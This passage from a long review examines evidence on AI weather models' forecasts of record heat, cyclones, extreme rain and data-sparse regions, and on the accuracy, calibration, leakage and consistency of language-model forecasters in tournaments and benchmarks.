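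The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, as if temperatures in each place could not go far beyond the extremes in the training data. HRES had a mild version of this problem for heat and wind, but its error for cold records hardly depended on the margin. The AI models forecast too few records overall. They also tended to miss the same ones, and Zhang and colleagues think this may be because the models shared training data.

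Wessel and colleagues object that this compares two different kinds of forecast. A model trained on squared error forecasts an average, which mutes extremes even when the model works perfectly, whereas HRES is one run of a physics-based model and may land above or below that average. In their data for heat records in 2022, HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's own physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time and had much smaller errors, although the same forecasting system produced both. Comparing an average with a single run can therefore produce a gap that looks like a difference between models.

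### The forecaster's dilemma

A second objection is that choosing which days to evaluate because they turned out extreme penalises even a perfect forecaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) analyses this problem in detail.

Suppose the outcome is

$$Y=\mu+\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the part that a forecaster can know in advance and $\varepsilon$ is unpredictable noise. Both are standard normal and independent of each other. A perfect forecaster states a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, and its 90% interval, $\mu\pm1.645$, contains 90% of outcomes. Now look only at outcomes above their 95th percentile, which is 2.33. Given an outcome $y$, the expected noise is $y/2$, so on average half of an unusually high outcome was foreseeable and half was chance. The selected outcomes average 2.92, while the forecasts for them average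 1.46. The share inside the interval is

$$P\bigl(|\varepsilon|\le 1.645\mid Y>2.33\bigr)\approx 0.60.$$

Suppose summer highs in Paris average 30°C, and each day's high is the best possible forecast plus random noise, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2°C. The hottest 5% of days would then average 35.8°C, but the forecasts for those days would average 32.9°C. An inquiry limited to those days would find the forecaster almost 3°C too cool and badly overconfident, although nobody could have done better with the information available. If the inquiry instead took the 5% of days with the highest forecasts, the forecaster's 90% intervals would contain the outcome 90% of the time, because the noise is independent of the forecast.

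Judging forecasts only on cases selected by their outcome can also make a bad forecaster look good. In a simulation of 10,000 cases, Lerch and colleagues compared a perfect forecaster with an "extremist" who added 2.5 units to every perfect forecast. The extremist's average error was about four times as large over all cases (2.51 against 0.64), but smaller on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.16 against 1.35). *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after a disaster do best by exaggerating the risk every time, since nobody will count the false alarms.

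Zhang and colleagues ran two checks for this problem. One compared precision, the share of forecast records that happened, with recall, the share of actual records that the model had forecast. They shifted each model's forecasts up or down by various multiples of their usual variability to let a model with muted forecasts compensate. HRES still had the higher precision at the same recall.

Their other check selected cases by forecast, keeping only those in which HRES and the operational version of GraphCast both predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate. The conditional-mean argument doesn't explain this result. When days are chosen using only information available beforehand, forecasting the true average of possible outcomes gives the smallest expected squared error. If GraphCast had been forecasting that average, HRES could have beaten it only by luck or through better information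 about the starting state. GraphCast also had an advantage, because its developers fine-tuned this version on data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year. Some of its error on records was therefore probably a real fault. However, the check covers only one AI model and a much smaller set of events, all of which both models had predicted.

Wessel and colleagues, however, cite two recent studies in which statistical correction showed that single AI forecasts contained more information about extremes than their physics-based counterparts. Those corrections were fitted and judged on the same data, which tends to overstate their performance.

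### Ensembles in the heat of 2022

Wessel and colleagues avoided both difficulties by comparing ensembles with ensembles and scoring every day, whether or not a record was broken. They used temperature forecasts for 2022 at about 352,000 land grid cells, made 12 hours to five days ahead. For each cell, month and hour, they fixed a threshold in advance at the highest ERA5 temperature from 1979 to 2017. They then scored each forecast on the probability it gave of exceeding that threshold.

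The two AI entrants were GenCast and WeatherNext 2 (the public name of FGN). Google had adapted both to run from ECMWF's live data. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was entered in two versions, one raw and one corrected with EMOS, a common post-processing method that uses past errors to adjust an ensemble's average and spread.

During London's record heat on 19 July 2022, the midday temperature was higher than all 50 members of the physics-based ensemble had forecast three and a half days, 36 hours and 12 hours ahead. At 36 and 12 hours ahead, the AI ensembles still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed. But their early forecasts for Brussels on the same day were too hot.

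The table below shows the results for all records in 2022. The Brier scores and occurrence ratios are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last column covers all lead times.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the raw physics-based ensemble | Occurrence ratio | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, post-processed | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
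| GenCast | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | about 0.97 | 9–17% |

An occurrence ratio of 1.48 means that about three records were broken for every two the raw ensemble predicted. WeatherNext 2's ratio is close to the ideal of 1. The amounts by which temperatures passed the record thresholds also closely matched the AI ensembles' forecast distributions.

The last column is harder to interpret because its cases were selected by outcome. A perfect 50-member ensemble would have every member below the outcome on only 2% of all days, but on nearly a fifth of the hottest 5% of days in the Paris example. A miss rate of 9–17% on records is therefore not evidence of a fault. A low miss rate doesn't prove quality either, since the post-processed ensemble matched the AI models on this measure but forecast about 39% more records than occurred. Selection by outcome doesn't account for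 the raw ensemble's result, because it missed the most records and also forecast too few.

The figure of 1.48 probably overstates how poorly the raw physics-based ensemble performs on afternoon heat. This study's three-day forecasts are for midnight Greenwich time, when it is night over most of the world's land, and the ensemble was much better calibrated by day. Even so, the AI ensembles' lead in the scores was larger by day than by night.

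Not every AI ensemble did this well. NeuralGCM doesn't forecast surface temperature, so Wessel and colleagues tested its forecasts for 2020 of air temperature about 1.5 km up. For record temperatures, they found no statistically clear difference between NeuralGCM and the physics-based ensemble.

### The ranking depends on the data taken as truth

These scores all depend on which dataset is treated as the true weather. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of the current atmosphere that HRES starts from. When they used ERA5 instead, much of the AI ensembles' advantage on records disappeared. The physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score three days ahead, when it was night over most land, but the AI ensembles were ahead again at three and a half days, when it was daytime.

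The two datasets often differ on which records were broken. ERA5 contains 622,799 record cases for 2022 and the operational analysis contains 795,818, but they share only 317,268. Many of the others nearly match, such as a record one grid cell away or a day later. The datasets differ partly because the operational analysis has a grid of about 9 km and ERA5 one of about 31 km, so the analysis shows differences between valleys and summits that ERA5 smooths away. A model adjusted to the analysis reproduces those differences and is penalized for them when scored against ERA5. By contrast, an older GenCast, trained only on ERA5, was the worst of the models against the operational analysis in forecasts for 2020, but clearly better than the physics-based ensemble against ERA5.

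Station thermometers provide a better test, though not a fully independent one, because both datasets already use station readings. The AI ensembles again outperformed the physics-based ensemble when checked against 5,778 stations. WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's Brier score for records by 10% at a lead time of three days and by 19% at three and a half days. But about half of the station records (50–52%) were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. A forecast for a grid cell about 25 km across leaves out much of what makes one valley or street hotter than the next. Forecasts that are well calibrated on the grid may therefore need local correction to be well calibrated for a single town.

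The study also covers only one variable and one year, 2022, which Alet and colleagues had already used to check their choices while designing WeatherNext 2. They kept 2023 for the final test. Some of the records may not have been new to the AI models either. The study defines records using data only through 2017, but Google fine-tuned GenCast afresh for each forecast year on data up to the start of that year, so the version that forecast 2022 had learned from the heat of 2018 to 2021. ECMWF has also changed its physics-based ensemble since the period studied, halving its grid spacing in June 2023.

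### Cyclones: better tracks, weaker winds

A tropical cyclone forecast must predict both where the storm will be and how strong it will be. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, by Nathan Chalumeau and colleagues, scores the two separately. For each storm, the researchers used ensembles that started 12 hours before the first recorded wind. They located the storm in every ensemble member and smoothed the positions into a probability map. The position score was the logarithm of the probability density at the storm's actual location.

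In 2025, FGN scored better on this measure than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast scored better for 78%. The average score difference means that FGN typically put about two and a half times as much probability density on the storm's true position as the ensemble did. The older GenCast, trained only on ERA5, had a much smaller advantage. It scored better than the ensemble for 68% of 106 storms between 2021 and 2023, and typically put only about 20% more density on the true position.

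The score leaves out members in which the storm never appeared, and Chalumeau and colleagues dropped 12 of the 53 storms of 2025 because too few members contained them. Counting the members that missed the storm would probably not have hurt FGN, because over all 53 storms, 79% of its members contained the storm, against 66% for the physics-based ensemble. However, in TCBench, another benchmark from 2026, an American physics-based ensemble beat the AI ensembles on cyclone tracks, though the benchmark used different models, seasons and scores.

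FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds for roughly the first half of the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed within 10%. The AI ensembles' spread was also too narrow, and the observed wind too often exceeded every member's forecast, while the physics-based ensemble's spread was too wide. Some underestimation is expected because the study includes only storms that reached hurricane strength, which again selects cases by outcome. But the physics-based ensemble was tested on the same storms, so selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

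The training data are a more likely cause. ERA5 understates the strongest cyclone winds, and the winds in FGN and GenCast stayed close to ERA5's even after Google fine-tuned both models on ECMWF's operational analysis, which has stronger winds. Both models reproduced the link between a storm's wind and its central pressure, with rank correlations of −0.83 in FGN and −0.84 in GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the analysis. Correcting the storms' strength might therefore remove much of the error without distorting their structure, but Chalumeau and colleagues did not test this.

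The FourCastNet experiment helps explain why a model can predict a storm's track well but its strength poorly. Sun and colleagues trained networks without strong storms, roughly those of Category 3 and above. This removed a quarter of the training data, so they also trained control networks that kept the strong storms but omitted as many cases at random. On 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, the control networks did about as well as those trained on all the data, which showed that the smaller quantity of data didn't explain the difference in performance. The networks trained without strong storms predicted tracks about as well as the others, but the pressure in their storms barely fell below 980 hPa, while a Category 5 storm in ERA5 falls below 970 hPa.

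Large-scale winds steer cyclones, and these winds are common, so a model can learn about tracks from ordinary weather, but it can learn about high intensity only from strong storms. FourCastNet is an older model, and the training data of today's generative models include Category 5 storms, so the FourCastNet experiment is mainly a warning about storms stronger than any in the record.

### Extreme rain

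The best-studied case of unprecedented rain is the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, averaged the rainfall over a square of about 100 km around the city. This average peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours in ERA5, while the highest value for that area in the training data was 33 mm. GraphCast forecast 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi's five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm, but its one-day forecast reached 44 mm. Since the event was equally rare at both lead times, FuXi's lower five-day figure probably came from smoothing.

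The same study shows that GraphCast underestimated rainfall even in storms well within the range of its training data. Sun and colleagues examined the five heaviest comparable storms in the Northern Hemisphere between 2020 and 2023, each with about 90 mm or more of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts predicted only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included such a storm with 126 mm.

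The forecaster's dilemma applies here too, because the researchers chose those five storms after they turned out to be the heaviest. GraphCast forecasts an average, so even a perfect version would have underpredicted their rainfall by some amount. The researchers also checked every forecast from April 2024 and found that GraphCast predicted very heavy rain too rarely, especially in the tropics. Any model that forecasts an average would have this fault. A generative model might not, but these experiments didn't test one.

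ECMWF found that its own physics-based model had forecast the Dubai storm fairly accurately. Sun and colleagues did not compare their AI model with it, so their result does not show that AI models outperform physics-based ones either. ERA5 is also a questionable reference for rainfall because it has large regional biases, which led Zhang and colleagues to exclude rain from their test of record-breaking weather.

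### Places with few observations

Forecasts tend to be worst where observations are scarce, and AI models don't remove this problem. Like a physics-based model, an AI model needs an accurate starting state. It also learns from a reanalysis that is less reliable there.

Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, compared GraphCast, GenCast and FGN with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on rainfall over Africa between 2020 and 2025. They first recalibrated every model in the same way, using the rain that had followed similar forecasts in the same climate zone. They then scored the results against three datasets that combine satellite and rain-gauge measurements, because no single dataset is reliable across the whole continent.

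FGN and GraphCast improved on the physics-based ensemble by a median of about 5%, counting only places where the difference was statistically significant. Against IMERG, the dataset most favourable to the AI models, the gain reached 7–10% in parts of eastern and southern Africa and 3–5% in the Congo Basin, where sparse observations limit the accuracy of any forecast's starting conditions. Around Cameroon and Gabon, the gain in the June–September rainy season fell from more than 15% one day ahead to 2–5% at longer range. Above 2,000 metres the AI models had no meaningful advantage, and by one dataset the physics-based ensemble was slightly better, probably because its finer grid represents mountains more accurately.

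The choice of reference dataset mattered even more for rainfall than for heat. When scored against CHIRPS, the dataset most widely used to monitor drought in Africa, every model except GraphCast did worse over the continent as a whole than climatology, the long-run distribution of rain for the time of year. The poor scores came from dry areas. Nath and colleagues suspect the problem is in CHIRPS, which sets rainfall to zero where the long-run average is zero, but they can't rule out a fault in the models without station data, which are scarce in much of Africa. Their scores also cover all rain, so they are weak evidence of how well the models predict floods.

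In the record-heat study, Wessel and colleagues found a similar regional pattern. WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's Brier score by 31–32% in Asia, and the gains were smallest in Africa and the southern mid-latitudes. GenCast's advantage for records in Australia was only 1–2%. One year of weather can distort regional figures like these, because a few heatwaves may account for most of a region's records.

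Global averages hide such differences. *SAFE* (2025) describes a tool that breaks scores down by country, income and land cover. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026), a review, cites a finding by the economists Manuel Linsenmeier and Jeffrey Shrader that seven-day temperature forecasts in rich countries were more accurate than one-day forecasts in poor ones. That gap is far older than AI forecasting. The review also cites a comparison in which ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, improved on HRES most in wealthier and more densely populated regions, so AI can improve forecasts everywhere and still widen the gap.

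### Heat is better understood than storms or rain

For heat up to five days ahead, the evidence now favours good generative models over the kind of physics-based ensemble that ECMWF ran in 2022. The generative models gave better probabilities for heat records, and the comparison with weather stations supports this. The failures of single-forecast AI models are not a reason to distrust an ensemble such as WeatherNext 2 on a typical record-breaking day.

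It is less clear how well the models forecast heat far beyond any record. Zhang and colleagues found that errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken, and Wessel and colleagues did not separate their results by margin. Most records are broken by a small amount, so good calibration across all of them could hide poor calibration on the few broken by 5°C, which are also the days when a city is least prepared.

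The best AI ensembles are clearly ahead at predicting where cyclones will go, at least for the storms of 2025. Their probabilities for extreme wind are not yet trustworthy without correction. The comparison included only real storms, so how often the ensembles predict dangerous storms that never form is unknown. Measuring that would require forecasts from whole seasons, including weeks without storms.

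There is even less evidence on extreme rain. Most of it comes from single forecasts and a handful of events, judged against datasets that give different rainfall totals. The method that worked for heat may not be enough for rain, since temperature varies smoothly and provides hundreds of thousands of record cases in a year. Wessel and colleagues warn that there may be too few cyclones and extreme downpours for the same kind of test.

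## How far can the probabilities of language-model forecasters be trusted?

Extreme rain is too rare to test weather models well, and the shortage of test cases is worse for language-model forecasters. Each question resolves only once, and a whole season of a leading tournament has only about 300 questions. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. It is less clear whether events they give a 2% chance happen 2% of the time, and hardly anyone has measured how well they do on the kinds of question that large decisions usually depend on.

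### From a question to a probability

The online forecasting platform Metaculus runs 65 simple bots to compare language models. Each bot searches the internet for news about a question and puts a summary into a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt contains instructions to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, along with a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The model responds to the prompt five times, and the bot combines the five probabilities into one.

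The best systems do more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes the system then leading ForecastBench, the institute's continuously updated test of AI forecasting. This system, from the British start-up Cassi, generates sub-questions and search queries and discards irrelevant or outdated results. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

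Bots with extra steps have begun to outperform simple ones. In the second quarter of 2025, one of Metaculus's simple bots came second out of 96 in the platform's AI tournament, but in spring 2026 the best of them came 18th out of 173. Combining forecasts helps only when the added forecasts are good. In the spring 2026 tournament, teams of two to ten leading bots did slightly better than the top bot alone, and much larger teams did worse.

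### As accurate as the best human forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best language model still trailed superforecasters in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081, and projects parity for late 2026.

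By July 2026, a little earlier than expected, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish the accuracy of Cassi's system, or of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, from that of the superforecasters. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The other entries had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

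The superforecasters in this comparison answered only once, in July 2024. The institute compares them with today's systems by adjusting for the difficulty of different questions, and acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasting.

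Metaculus's tournaments largely meet it. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their records, answer the same questions as the bots in the same period and can discuss them with one another. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against them is

$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}},$$

where each $p$ is the probability that a team gave to the outcome that occurred. Zero means a draw. The last column below translates the average score into the probability that the bots would have given where the professionals gave 80%.

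| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 73% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 80% |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a p-value of 0.935; the interval in the table is calculated from that value. As a team, the ten best bots could still be somewhat worse or somewhat better than the professionals, but the large gap of 2025 has gone. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer.

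The Metaculus Cup is an open contest between people and AI systems. On 5 September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. The winning bot came from Jeffrey Liang, who estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The Cup is weaker evidence of parity than the matches against professionals, because its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. It also gives the most points to whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which probably favours a program that can revise its forecasts day and night. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results.

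### How much comes from the market price

On ForecastBench's market questions, entrants can see the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. The superforecasters saw this price too. Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, so the model may have done little more than repeat them.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by copying the displayed market price. On the benchmark's scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In August 2026, copying would have scored 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Most entries would have scored higher by copying. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price on the day forecasts were due, a slightly harder standard because that price was ten days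 more recent than the displayed one. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after correction for multiple tests.

Cassi's system came closest, with a Brier score 0.022 better than the market's (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040). Dominus argues that the system should be tested separately, without the correction, because the institute had already singled it out in July. But the institute chose it for its high score on many of the same questions, which biases that test in its favour. The system's forecasts probably add a little information beyond the market price.

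When no market exists for a question, a model's performance without a market price is the more relevant measure. ForecastBench's own baseline models score 68.1 with the price in the prompt and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than answering 50% every time, but they lack the tools that tournament systems have. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer test, in which GPT-5.1 had a search engine but prediction-market sites were blocked. Its Brier score on 243 market questions was 0.145, while market prices score about 0.08 across ForecastBench as a whole. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ and GPT-5.1 is a year old, but the gap is large.

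Even expert users may get less independent judgement than they expect. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did as well as the market. According to its explanation for one forecast, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers. A bank that already watches those trackers would learn little from that forecast.

Trading profits don't show on their own whether a forecaster's probabilities can be trusted, because they also depend on timing, the size of the bets and luck. One developer at the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites an experiment in which six leading language models traded with real money for 57 days and all lost money on Kalshi.

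### A good score can hide overconfidence

These contests measure accuracy, of which calibration is only one part. If we sort $N$ forecasts into groups with similar probabilities, the Brier score splits into three terms:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar p_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

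Group $k$ has $n_k$ forecasts with average probability $\bar p_k$, and a share $\bar o_k$ of the events they predicted happened. The share of events that happened across all the questions is $\bar o$. Discrimination measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, and uncertainty depends only on the questions.

Miscalibration adds only 0.01 to the overconfident forecaster's score of 0.10 in the rainy town, while uncertainty adds 0.21 and discrimination subtracts 0.12. A system that draws on many sources and separates likely from unlikely events well can therefore top a leaderboard even if its most confident forecasts are wrong more often than their probabilities imply.

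Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found overconfidence in five models with a test called KalshiBench. The models answered 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025, without access to search. When they were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15–32% of the time. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than a forecaster who gave every question the base rate of 40%, and even it was overconfident at both ends of the scale. Of the 20 events it gave an average chance of 95%, 14 happened. Of the 36 it gave an average chance of about 5%, 7 happened, though only about 2 would be expected at that probability.

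The study's worst result, for GPT-5.2, is probably an artefact. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once in 300 questions, so it seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose. Nel calculates calibration error as if these numbers were probabilities of "yes", which exaggerates the model's miscalibration. The model was still wrong on 28% of the answers in which it had more than 90% confidence.

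*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026) reports a larger test, with 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and again no search. On the more recent half of the questions, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate. Newer versions were no better than older ones. This small advantage over the base rate may partly reflect memory, because the recent questions start at the end of June 2025, before the stated training cutoffs of three of the models.

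Both studies tested models without search, so their figures don't apply directly to Cassi or its rivals, which use it. But tournament rankings don't show that search has eliminated the overconfidence, and de Neufville reports that AI agents are still sometimes too confident in their reasoning. For current systems, the evidence is much better on accuracy than on calibration near 0 and 100%.

The small number of resolved forecasts will make that hard to change. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a Brier advantage of 0.02 over the market. Testing forecasts of rare events takes more. Suppose a system gives a 1% chance to 30 of a tournament's 300 questions, and the true chance is 3%. There is a 40% probability that none of the 30 events happens, so the system could easily finish the tournament with no sign of the error.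 Yet someone who relied on it to insure against those events would face expected losses three times as high as its forecasts implied.

### Leakage in backtests

Testing a system on past questions provides more data. According to Hindustan Times, start-ups give their systems snapshots of old information and replay the same questions with different instructions, as often as they like. The weakness of these backtests is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the forecaster. A search may return an article written after the event, or an old page that someone has since updated. The model's training data may also include the outcome. A snapshot can't prevent this, because it limits only what the system can look up.

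A little leakage can noticeably inflate a system's measured accuracy. Suppose a system has a Brier score of 0.20 on questions it must forecast, but its training data contain the answer to one question in ten. Its overall score falls to 0.18. That improvement is about as large as Cassi's whole advantage over the market, and it would disappear once the system was used to forecast events that hadn't happened yet.

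Developers sometimes tell the model to ignore anything that happened after a certain date. Li and colleagues cite 2026 research that found this doesn't reproduce real ignorance. The instruction changes the prompt but not the network's parameters, which already contain knowledge of later events. That knowledge can still influence which scenarios the model considers, what it searches for and how much weight it gives each piece of evidence. The written reasoning may never mention the outcome, so reading it is not a reliable way to detect this influence.

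Yuan and colleagues took stronger precautions by choosing questions published after GPT-5.1's training data ended and excluding from search any pages published or updated after each question's release. Even these measures may not make comparisons between models of different ages fair. FutureSearch, which tests models on its own past questions, found no sign in a sample of search queries that Claude Opus 5 already knew the outcomes. But the model's training ended closer to the events than that of some rivals, so it had more information about the news of spring 2026 and could search more precisely. The company couldn't rule out that this improved its results.

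Only forecasts made before the outcome is known avoid this problem. ForecastBench collects forecasts this way, as Epoch AI notes, and so do the Metaculus contests. Their results take months to arrive but deserve more weight than those of any backtest.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

Some errors can be detected before the outcome is known. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a system that, in two separate queries about an election, gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so at least one of these probabilities must be wrong.

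Acting on such numbers can guarantee a loss. With tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, someone who trusts both forecasts would pay 50 cents for a ticket on a win by at least 5% and sell one on a win by at least 1% for 40 cents, spending a net 10 cents. If the candidate wins by at least 1% but less than 5%, the trader also owes $1. Otherwise, either both tickets pay or neither does, so the trader loses just the 10 cents.

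The contradictions arise because the system researches each question separately and may concentrate on party politics in one run and the economy in another. They are common and often large. When Yuan and colleagues' GPT-5.1 forecaster estimated the probabilities of an event and its opposite, the total typically differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points (root-mean-square error). For sets of three or more alternatives, exactly one of which had to happen, the total typically differed by 47 points.

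Replacing both election forecasts with 45% would remove the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% for the smaller win and 40% for the larger, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the forecast for the smaller win was already right, and the change makes it wrong. Moving to the nearest consistent set of forecasts can't increase the total squared distance from the true probabilities, but it can make the forecast someone needs less accurate.

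A method published by Yuan and colleagues in November 2026 uses the reasoning behind the forecasts to decide which to change. For each question, a language model writes related ones: the opposite event, a full set of alternatives, and an ordered series of stricter and looser versions. The forecaster answers them all separately. A smaller model then revises each probability using all the answers and their reasoning. Its training penalises inaccuracy, contradictions and large departures from the original forecasts about equally.

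On 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, this method improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and reduced the measures of inconsistency by 82–90%. The typical gap between 100% and the sum of the probabilities for an event and its opposite fell to about 7 points. Replacing the forecasts with the nearest consistent set of probabilities improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved it by 6.6% but left about half of the inconsistency. A language model that reconciled the forecasts without being trained for the task removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. Without access to the written reasoning, the method improved the score by only 2.7%, which is good evidence that the reasoning contains information missing from the probabilities.

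Consistent forecasts can still all be wrong, and the method handles only small groups of questions related in those three ways. A government analyst with forecasts for a war, an oil price and an election would have to work out how they constrain one another, and the constraints would rarely be as exact as those between two margins of victory.

### The questions that decisions turn on

Tournament organisers need questions with quick and clear answers. In spring 2026 Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. It annulled 30 of its 327 questions. ForecastBench has a similar bias. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in April 2026 that most of the questions resolved by then were those with the shortest horizons. A minister who wants to know whether a ceasefire will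 hold has no detailed written definition of "hold", and can't annul the question if the answer proves unclear.

AI forecasts over several years are almost untested, because competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge on such questions. People ask AI systems these questions anyway. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes a session with Autocast, a Metaculus tool that accepts any question, on the chances of a war between the United States and China and of AI killing 80% of humanity by 2100. A system can answer these as readily as a question about Tesla's deliveries, but its record on Tesla is weak evidence that its long-range forecasts can be trusted.

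Rules that work for ordinary questions can fail on high-stakes ones. About two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved "no", so a forecaster who leans toward the status quo will usually do well. AI progress has been an exception. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI solved one within months. One such surprise proves little, since 5% events should sometimes happen, but these forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Errors in the same direction are especially harmful to an organisation whose plans all depend on the same subject.

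Many decisions also depend on conditional questions, about what will happen if something else happens first. In the Forecasting Research Institute's test about a year ago, the AI systems that did badly on these questions seemed not to fully grasp the concept. The institute's experts think AI is still behind top superforecasters on such questions and expect it to improve gradually. A new benchmark should give a better measure within months. Cassi, by contrast, is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, but the company's assessment of its own product is not independent.

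Scoring conditional forecasts is slow because a forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If the conditions have a 20% chance on average, it takes about 1,750 questions to get 350 that can be scored.

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not be enough for an official to decide what to do. Suppose a city wants to know whether opening cooling shelters lowers the chance of a day with more than 20 heat deaths, and the true figures are as follows.

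| Weather | Share of summer days | Chance that shelters open | Chance of over 20 deaths, shelters open | Chance of over 20 deaths, shelters closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe heat | 20% | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| Other | 80% | 10% | 2% | 4% |

Shelters reduce the risk in both kinds of weather. But they mostly open in severe heat, so the chance of more than 20 deaths is 21% on days when they open and 5% on days when they stay closed. A well-calibrated forecaster asked "if the shelters open, how likely are more than 20 deaths?" should answer 21%, and an official who compared that with 5% might keep them shut. The causal question is what would happen if the city opened them whatever the weather. To answer it, we average over the weather $w$ with its ordinary frequencies:

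$$\sum_w P(w)\,P(\text{over 20 deaths}\mid\text{open},w)=0.2\times0.30+0.8\times0.02=7.6\%.$$

The same calculation with the shelters closed gives 13.2%, so opening them is right.

AI forecasters could in principle do this for many background conditions at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a panel of people but manageable for a program. At least one company tries something similar, according to Astral Codex Ten, though no study has measured how well it works. The calculation also fails if it leaves out a condition that matters, such as the weather in this example.

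Nobody can observe what would have happened if a city had acted differently, so causal forecasts are difficult to check. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on from there many times. They can then compare the forecast with the decision's true effect. The game is much simpler than a real city or economy, but the tests should at least show whether the systems can tell a conditional question from a causal one.

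## Do simulated patients, publics and markets hold up outside the data they learned from?

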